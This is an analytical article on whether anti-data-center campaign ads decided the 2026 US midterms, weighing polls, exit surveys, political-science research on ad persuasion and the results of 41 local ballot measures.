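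Data centers use far less water nationally than farms do, so the idea that they are using up the country's water is wrong. But people can't easily replace a depleted well with water from a wet state, so low national use doesn't rule out a crisis for farmers in southern New Mexico. A crisis there also isn't evidence of one in Wisconsin.

Land is similar. Axios reported that companies had proposed or started more than 3,000 data centers, on top of over 4,000 already operating. Even if every new one took 1,000 acres of farmland, which is more than most would need, the total would be

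3,000 × 1,000 = 3 million acres

The United States has about 880 million acres of farmland, so this would be roughly a third of 1 percent. At that scale, data centers don't threaten the national food supply, but they could still take much of the best land in a township or raise prices for farmers who rent.

People who live near data centers can also lose wildlife and quiet. In Hilliard, Ohio, Amazon broke ground on a site that runs from a playground almost to an elementary school. One resident no longer saw deer coming out of the trees and farmland beside the park, and her friend could now hear the highway from her house, according to a Washington Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished. These losses are real to the people who live there, but they are hard to measure and easy for supporters of data centers who live elsewhere to dismiss.

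### Lasting jobs

The industry's ads promised well-paid jobs, and Trump said in August that "the jobs are enormous". Critics answered that a data center is mostly a warehouse of computers with few people in it. Experts cited by The Washington Post partly supported both sides, saying that the projects create thousands of short-term construction jobs but fewer permanent ones.

In a hypothetical case, 1,500 people work for two years to build a data center, and 100 people then run it. The builders do 3,000 years of work in total, which the permanent staff would need 30 years to match. Many of the builders may also live elsewhere and leave when they finish. Construction unions and the residents of a town can therefore judge the same project very differently.

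With so many data centers planned in Ohio, an electrician could move from one project to the next for years. Levy found union locals hurrying to recruit apprentices and expand training centers, and national union leaders said their membership was growing faster than ever. Tim Burga, president of the Ohio AFL-CIO, the state's main labor federation, said there were also "good union jobs" in maintaining the buildings and keeping them secure.

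Union leaders have an interest in promoting the work, but apprentices and new training centers are hard to fake. The boom has created a lot of jobs. They depend on companies continuing to build, and a statewide moratorium would put many of them at risk, even though few are inside a finished data center.

The complaint about jobs is strongest when it concerns tax breaks. A state that gives up $1 billion a year in revenue could instead spend the money on schools, roads or other employers, which would also create jobs. To justify the tax break as a way to create jobs, its supporters would have to show that it creates more than the alternatives would, counting only projects that wouldn't have come without it.

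## Did the ads change votes or policy?

Democrats won most of the prominent races in which they had attacked Republicans over data centers, but they also made large gains in states with far less of this advertising. Research on political ads suggests that these ads changed few votes in the big statewide races, probably too few to decide Ohio's Senate race. Voters' opposition to data centers was clearer in local ballot measures on the issue, where they sided against the industry in 40 of 41. Politicians and investors have since reacted as though the election had been a defeat for data centers, so the ads may affect policy more than they affected votes.

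### Who won

Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate seat with 50.2 percent of the vote to Jon Husted's 44.9. AP's *Sherrod Brown flips Senate seat in Ohio for Democrats* (2026) called the seat crucial to the party's strategy for retaking the Senate. Trump had carried Ohio by 11 points in 2024, when Brown lost his old Senate seat. Democrats also won the governorship, with Amy Acton beating Vivek Ramaswamy. Kristina Knickerbocker won the House seat of Mike Turner, whom a Democratic super PAC had attacked over data centers.

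In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Greg Abbott by 52.8 to 45.7 percent, and James Talarico won the Senate race. Keisha Lance Bottoms won Georgia's governorship. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) noted that the Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all campaigned on hard-line positions. All three states are data center hot spots.

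Josh Shapiro's reelection in Pennsylvania fits this pattern less well. He, Husted and Abbott had all welcomed large data centers before turning against the companies, yet Shapiro won and the two Republicans lost. A record of recruiting the industry would predict only the two losses, while party predicts all three results. Shapiro also faced an opponent with much less money and had changed his position by August, so his win doesn't prove that voters had forgiven him.

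### A swing across the whole country

Democrats took both chambers of Congress. By the morning after the election, at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts had changed hands, according to an AP count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a bulletin from the election reference site Ballotpedia, reported that Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats by November 5, while Republicans had not increased their numbers in any chamber.

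The largest of those legislative gains were in North Carolina, Indiana and Missouri, none of which was among the five states where campaigns spent the most on data center ads. A candidate who ran such ads and won by a few points may therefore have won because it was a very good year for Democrats.

The Senate results show the same problem. Trapnell (2026), in *States that shifted most in the midterms*, compared the margin in each state with the margin in its 2022 Senate race. South Carolina moved about 30 points toward the Democrats, Kansas about 28 and North Carolina nearly 23. JD Vance had won Ohio's seat by 6.1 points in 2022, so its swing was

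6.1 + 5.3 = 11.4 points

Ohio had more data center advertising than any other state but less than half of Kansas's swing. Ohio's smaller swing could have causes other than the ads backfiring. In 2022, a sitting Republican senator won Kansas by 23 points, while Vance won Ohio's open seat by much less, so Republicans had a larger margin to lose in Kansas. Outside groups also spent more than $200 million to help Husted in Ohio, about twice what they spent to help Brown.

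Voters' opinion of the president explains the national result more easily. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, said before the vote that "the biggest factor right now is that Trump's popularity has plummeted" (Stevenson, 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*). In CNN's Ohio exit poll, 93 percent of people who approved of Trump voted for Husted and 85 percent of those who disapproved voted for Brown. Trump promoted data centers, so anger about them may have contributed to that disapproval, but he had given voters many other reasons to object.

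### One comparison: Texas's governor and lower offices

Comparing statewide races in Texas holds the national mood constant, because the same people voted on the same day for governor, lieutenant governor and comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. Hinojosa had campaigned on data centers for more than a year, and the published counts list no comparable campaign for either lower office. If her ads had worked, Abbott should have lost more support since 2022 than other Republicans on the ballot.

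| Office | Republican share, 2022 | Republican share, 2026 | Approximate fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 54.8% | 45.7% | 9 points |
| Lieutenant governor | 53.8% | 45.6% | 8 points |
| Comptroller | 56.4% | 46.2% | 10 points |

The estimated effect is the difference between two falls:

effect = fall in the governor's race − fall in the comparison race

Abbott's extra loss is 9 − 8 = 1 point compared with the lieutenant governor's race and 9 − 10 = −1 point compared with the comptroller's race. The negative figure would mean that he did slightly better than expected. Because the sign depends on which race is used, the results are consistent with a small effect or none.

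The comparison between Abbott and Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor, is fairer because both were long-serving incumbents. The comptroller who won easily in 2022 had since resigned, and his party's new nominee, Don Huffines, may have been a weaker candidate. The national trackers may also have missed ads about data centers in the races for lower offices.

The comparison would also miss any damage Hinojosa's ads did to the whole party. If rural voters angry about a power line voted against every Republican on the ballot, all three shares would fall together. The result is therefore better evidence against a large loss of votes for Abbott personally than against a loss for Texas Republicans as a group.

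### Ohio's polls before and after the ads

In Ohio, at least seven pollsters surveyed the Senate race both before and after mid-July, when Brown released the ad that called Husted "the face of data centers". Comparing each pollster's later results only with its own earlier ones avoids most of the differences in method between pollsters.

| Pollster | Before the ad | After the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, registered voters | Brown +8 (May 28–June 1) | Brown +8 (August 6–10), Brown +7 (October 15–19) |
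| New York Times and Siena, likely voters | Husted +3 (June 15–28) | Brown +3 (September 22–October 1), Brown +5 (October 26–November 1) |
| Bowling Green State University and YouGov | Husted +3 (April 7–14) | Brown +3 (September 1–10), Brown +6 (September 29–October 9) |
| Echelon Insights | Husted +6 (April 3–9) | Tie (October 16–23) |
| Quantus Insights | Husted +2 (March 13–14) | Tie or Brown +1 (September 21–23) |
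| Emerson College | Husted +3 (December 6–8, 2025) | Husted +2 (October 31–November 1) |
| Tulchin Research | Brown +5 (June 2–4) | Brown +4 (July 29–August 4) |

Fox News's August poll gave Brown the 8-point lead that appeared alongside the Republicans' gloomy memo, the same lead he had before the ad. By their last polls, the Times and Siena had found an 8-point swing to Brown, and Bowling Green had found a 9-point swing. Echelon found a 6-point swing, while Quantus, Emerson and Tulchin found changes of 3 points or less. Bowling Green switched from registered to likely voters between polls, which may account for some of its change.

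The Times and Siena polls sampled 600 to 700 people each, which gives a margin of error of about 13 points on a change in the lead, so even the swing they found could be chance. If the swing was real, data centers were only one possible explanation. Brown's campaign had spent $64 million by mid-October, four times as much as Husted's, and Republicans were losing ground in other states over the same months.

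### What voters said about AI in exit polls

Exit polls provide the strongest evidence that data centers mattered. In NBC News's poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers crucial or a major factor in their choice for Congress. Ball (2026), in *The great American techlash*, concluded from this that the election result was almost as much a rejection of big tech as of Trump's movement.

The question doesn't support that conclusion. Voters can call any number of issues a major factor, and their answers, like those in the pre-election polls, don't show whether an issue changed their vote. The question also combined AI with data centers, so a Republican who wanted more AI spending to compete with China could also call it a major factor.

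A survey that makes people choose one issue gives a better idea of priorities. The Associated Press surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, as PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported. About 4 in 10 named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, according to PBS News. That leaves

100 − 40 − 30 = 30 percent

for immigration, health care, crime, AI and everything else together. Only a small part of the electorate can have treated data centers as the main issue, even if more than half cared about them.

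CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. Large majorities nationally and in every Senate battleground opposed a data center in their own community, and most opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed a local data center but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

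The ads most needed to reach Republicans who dislike data centers. These voters had a reason to switch parties, but the exit poll suggests that few found it sufficient. Many may have seen no reason to switch after Republican candidates adopted similar positions. In Ohio, 7 percent of Republicans voted for Brown, but the exit poll can't show how many did so because of data centers.

Voters' concern about electricity prices is harder to isolate. *Energy affordability tops voter concerns in election set to shake up Congress* (DiGangi, 2026) ranked energy costs as voters' top concern. In ABC News' *Voter frustration about the economy went beyond gas prices, Voter Poll shows* (2026), three quarters of voters rated the economy "not good" or "poor". But the AP's results emphasize gasoline and groceries. Data centers don't raise the price of gasoline, so general anger about energy costs is weak evidence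 that the ads changed votes.

### How far political ads move votes

Political scientists have tested campaign persuasion for decades and have mostly found small effects. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters during real elections and researchers later compared them with voters who weren't contacted. Their best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero.

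Most of those experiments tested visits, phone calls and mail, so they are only indirect evidence about television. Kalla and Broockman also found that campaigns could persuade people in exceptional cases, when an opponent held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had worked hard to identify voters who might care. Support for data centers was unpopular by 2026, but Husted had abandoned much of his by August, so Brown was attacking Husted's earlier position.

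Persuasion also worked better in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't choose by party label. This suggests that data center ads had a better chance of changing minds in Georgia's Republican primary than in its general election.

Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested ads more directly in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (2020). In 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, they showed 49 ads to randomly chosen members of a sample of 34,000 people. An ad changed a candidate's rating by an average of about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and moved vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points. The effects were similarly small for attack ads and positive ads, and for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

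The Ohio result gives a sense of how much larger an effect Brown's ads would have needed. He won by 250,273 votes out of 4,686,101. A voter who switches from Husted to Brown changes the margin by two votes, so without the ads Husted would have tied if the number of people they had switched was

250,273 ÷ 2 = about 125,100 voters, or 2.7 percent of everyone who voted

That is almost four times the average effect that Coppock and his colleagues measured. People in their experiments usually saw an ad once, while a viewer in Cleveland might have seen Brown's dozens of times. Repetition could increase the effect, but Ohioans also saw a huge number of Republican ads on other subjects.

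#### Why lesser-known candidates are easier to damage

The 2016 experiments may understate the effect of ads in other contests, because almost every voter already had an opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, compared neighboring counties whose residents are often alike but see different numbers of ads because they are in different television markets. From 2000 to 2018, advertising had much larger effects in races for Congress, governor and lower state offices than in presidential races. It worked mainly by persuading people, not by increasing turnout.

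The likely reason is that people who know nothing about a candidate beyond what they just saw in an ad have little to weigh against it. Broockman and Kalla found support for this in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* (2023), a study of the 2020 presidential race. Information about Joe Biden persuaded people more than information about Trump, whom they already knew a lot about.

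Husted was more vulnerable to attack ads than most senators. He had been appointed to the Senate, and in a September poll by Bowling Green State University, a quarter of likely Ohio voters thought Brown was the incumbent. The ads could have given those voters their first clear impression of Husted. Their effect in Ohio could therefore have been several times the average in presidential races, but it would have had to be near the top of the plausible range to decide the seat.

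In research by Sides and his colleagues, the effect of campaign ads depends on one side's advertising advantage over the other. In the legislative race in the Philadelphia suburbs, where campaigns spent over $4 million on data center ads, the candidates were little known but the parties spent about the same amount. Their ads may have largely canceled each other out, even if both sides persuaded some voters.

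An ad's timing matters too. In 2006 Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas let researchers randomly choose when and where its first television ads would run. Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw reported in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) that the ads had a strong effect that soon faded. Most voters had probably forgotten Brown's July ad by November, so the heavy spending in September and October had a better chance of affecting the result.

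The subject of the data center ads doesn't by itself show whether they were more persuasive than average. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), by Luke Hewitt and colleagues, analyzed 146 experiments on 617 ads that American campaigns commissioned in 2018 and 2020. Some ads worked noticeably better than others, but common theories about what makes an ad persuasive were poor at predicting which ones. Democratic campaigns presumably tested their data center ads the same way. Unless they publish the results, outsiders have to assume those ads were about as persuasive as average.

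### The local ballot measures

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers. In *Data Centers on the Ballot*, Montminy (2026) called this the largest wave of such votes on record. By Bonatesta's count, voters chose the side less favorable to data centers on 40 of the 41 measures. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for certain developments.

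| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | 5 | Approved |
| Ban with exceptions, or on large data centers only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Nonbinding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Nonbinding statement of support | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezoning, permitted use or terms for a project | 6 | Defeated |
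| Review requirement in Harwood | 1 | Defeated |

Thirty-one of the 40 results were legally binding, including 17 full or partial bans, 11 of them in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio communities with outright bans, while Bonatesta counted three. Ballotpedia probably classed some of the five as partial bans because they allow narrow exceptions.

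Some measures would affect more than data centers. Grove City, Ohio, will now require a public vote on any development larger than 50 acres, and on smaller ones that need over 20 megawatts of power or half a million gallons of water a day. In Janesville, Wisconsin, voters must approve a project on a former General Motors site if it costs more than $450 million.

These votes are much better evidence of what people think about data centers than a Senate race is, because the question had no party label and wasn't tied to opinions of Trump. Two of the measures passed in Adams County, Ohio, which lies in a congressional district that Husted carried by 22 points. Many people there must have voted both for the restrictions and for a sitting senator who had recruited data centers.

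The places that voted aren't a random sample, so the results can't show how the rest of the country would vote. A measure usually reaches the ballot because a developer has proposed a project or residents have organized against one. But opponents didn't write all the measures, and voters also rejected every one that would have helped data centers, including four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio.

Candidates' ads may have helped in Ohio, which had 21 of the 41 measures and the most data center advertising. But all seven measures in Illinois went against the industry too, and Illinois was not among the leading states for those ads. Voters had also favored limits in all six local votes held earlier in the year. Local opposition seems to have been strong enough to win without much help from candidates for higher office.

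### A data center election?

The day after the vote, Transformer's editor judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) that AI had not decided people's votes, "except for certain local races and ballot measures". Heatmap News, which had tracked the growth of opposition for a year, similarly reported in *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) that concerns about data centers "probably didn't actually flip many votes".

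Others called the result a defeat for the technology industry. Mansoor (2026) wrote in The Intercept's *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* that voters had fought back against "tech oligarchs". The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Marx (2026) argued in *US midterms delivered a blow to tech’s AI ambitions* that Democratic attack ads had "a real impact on races" and gave Brown's race as the main example.

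Marx's evidence is the exit poll and the Democratic wins in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Those wins don't establish that data centers were the cause, because Kansas also elected a Democratic senator, for the first time since 1932, and it wasn't one of the main battlegrounds over data centers. Marx's claim about what the industry lost is better supported. A company that wants to build in Texas now has to deal with a governor who promised a moratorium, whatever the reason she won.

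The two readings answer different questions, so they conflict less than they first appear to. Heatmap News' *If This Was a Data Center Election, Data Centers Lost* (2026), published on election night, has a conditional title. An industry can be on the losing side of an election that was mainly about something else. But politicians who believe Husted lost his seat because of data centers may behave as Marx expects, even if Hashim is right about the voters.

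#### How the industry's candidates fared

Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants light regulation of AI, lost the only competitive general election race it entered, according to Hashim. Annie Andrews beat its candidate, Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, by about 4.5 points. Elon Musk spent more than $400 million on the election, according to a BBC figure that Marx cites, twice what he had reportedly planned in August, but Republicans still lost in Texas, his adopted home state.

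Groups critical of the industry did much better. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, reported that all 11 candidates targeted by two of them, Tomorrow Together and the Guardrails Alliance, lost. The record is impressive, but skeptics' attacks had been aimed overwhelmingly at Republicans, and it was a terrible year to be one. If each target already had a 90 percent chance of losing, the chance that all 11 would lose is

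0.9¹¹ = 0.31, or 31 percent

The true chance would be even higher, because Republicans tended to do well or badly together. Leading the Future's defeat in South Carolina has a similar explanation, since the state moved about 30 points toward the Democrats and $5.2 million was unlikely to offset that. Hashim nevertheless expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less than they did, which would weaken the network even if its ads were no worse than anyone else's.

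### What has changed since the vote

The governors and lawmakers elected in November take office in January 2027. So far, the ballot measures are the clearest change in policy. Several of the main proposals came before most of the ads. In March, Brookings' *How rising electric rates could affect the 2026 midterms* (2026) described candidates proposing new taxes on data centers, construction moratoriums and separate electricity rates for very large users.

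| Policy | When it began | Position after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' pledge to pay for their own power | March 2026, before most ads | Voluntary |
| Ohio's pause on new tax breaks | Spring 2026, before Brown's July ad | Democratic governor takes over in January |
| Local ballot measures | Six votes earlier in 2026 | 41 more on November 3, three due in December |
| Pennsylvania's limits on developers | August 2026, during the campaign | Shapiro reelected |
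| Statewide moratoriums in Texas and Ohio | Promised during the campaign | Awaiting new governors |

#### States and local governments

CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) reported that technology analysts expected the new Democratic governors to slow construction. In a note quoted by Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors of short-term moratoriums that could affect about 45 percent of the data center capacity planned in the United States. Much of that forecast depends on what governors can do without their legislatures.

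In all three states whose governorships changed hands, Republicans still control at least one legislative chamber. Democrats won the Texas House but not the Senate, so Hinojosa needs Republican votes to repeal the state's tax break. She may find some, since Abbott had promised to try to end it. Ohio Republicans kept both chambers but lost their supermajority in the House, so they should not be able to override Acton's vetoes of new tax breaks on their own, but she would need the legislature to pass a law repealing the existing exemption.

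Pennsylvania Democrats won the state Senate and kept the House, which gives Shapiro a chance to turn his August order into legislation. Wisconsin Democrats won both chambers and can now reconsider the tax incentives that lawmakers of both parties approved.

In *Voters elected governors to curb data centers*, Barrett (2026) warned that governors would find it harder to lower gas and grocery prices. Electric bills are also hard to lower, because a moratorium in one state can't stop data centers elsewhere on a shared grid from raising prices, and power plants take years to build. In four years, Democrats who promised lower bills could face the same kind of ad they ran against Husted.

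Local restrictions should take effect sooner. Through November, 46 of the 47 votes in 2026 went against data centers, including the six held before that month's measures. Clarksville, Arkansas, was due to vote in December on bonds for two projects, and Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban. Montminy reports that some local officials have faced recall elections over data centers. This gives other officials a reason to refuse a project before anyone organizes a petition.

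#### Congress

Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong law on advanced AI early in 2027. He thinks it will go beyond the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced before the election, by requiring safety standards, testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He also considers a federal moratorium on data centers possible. Such a law would need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 seats, in which case they would need four Republican votes.

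Trump could still veto it. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, emphasized that limit. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. With 56 senators and the 261 representatives that Hashim gave as the Democrats' likely maximum, they would need

67 − 56 = 11 Republican senators, and 290 − 261 = 29 Republican representatives

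A federal moratorium is unlikely while Trump supports data center construction. Hashim thinks Trump might sign an AI safety law, because he hates losing and may blame the advisers who tied him to the industry. Smith is more cautious in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), and expects state AI laws to keep differing even if Congress adopts a national standard.

Neither forecast has much to do with electric bills, the subject of many of the ads. Husted's bill on power costs will expire with the old Congress, and he won't be there to reintroduce it. Hasan Nazar of Crux, a clean energy finance company, told DiGangi that energy crises create openings for new policy, and that conditions for one were probably in place.

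#### The companies

Technology companies had begun making concessions before the vote. Amazon announced that it would stop using the nondisclosure agreements that had kept residents from learning who was behind a data center project. More companies were adopting cooling systems that reuse water, though Marx notes that the chemicals in them can create a different pollution problem. Both changes address complaints that residents had raised long before candidates put them in ads.

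Only 25 percent of voters were confident that companies would keep their March pledge on electricity costs, according to Cygnal's *National Voter Briefing* (2026), and 86 percent wanted laws to make data centers pay for their own grid connections and upgrades. Another voluntary pledge would probably do little to reduce opposition.

Data center stocks fell after the results. Musk wrote that data centers in space were "looking pretty appealing right now". The Information reported that Nvidia, the chipmaker, was looking at a more conventional option, retrofitting old telephone buildings. That could avoid some fights over farmland, but the computers would still need electricity.

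Analysts Revell consulted still expected AI investment to remain strong in 2027. Companies can move a project to a friendlier state, and they have already ordered equipment and begun building at many sites. The election may therefore change where they build and what they pay more than how much they build, at least until the new governors show whether they will enforce the moratoriums they promised.
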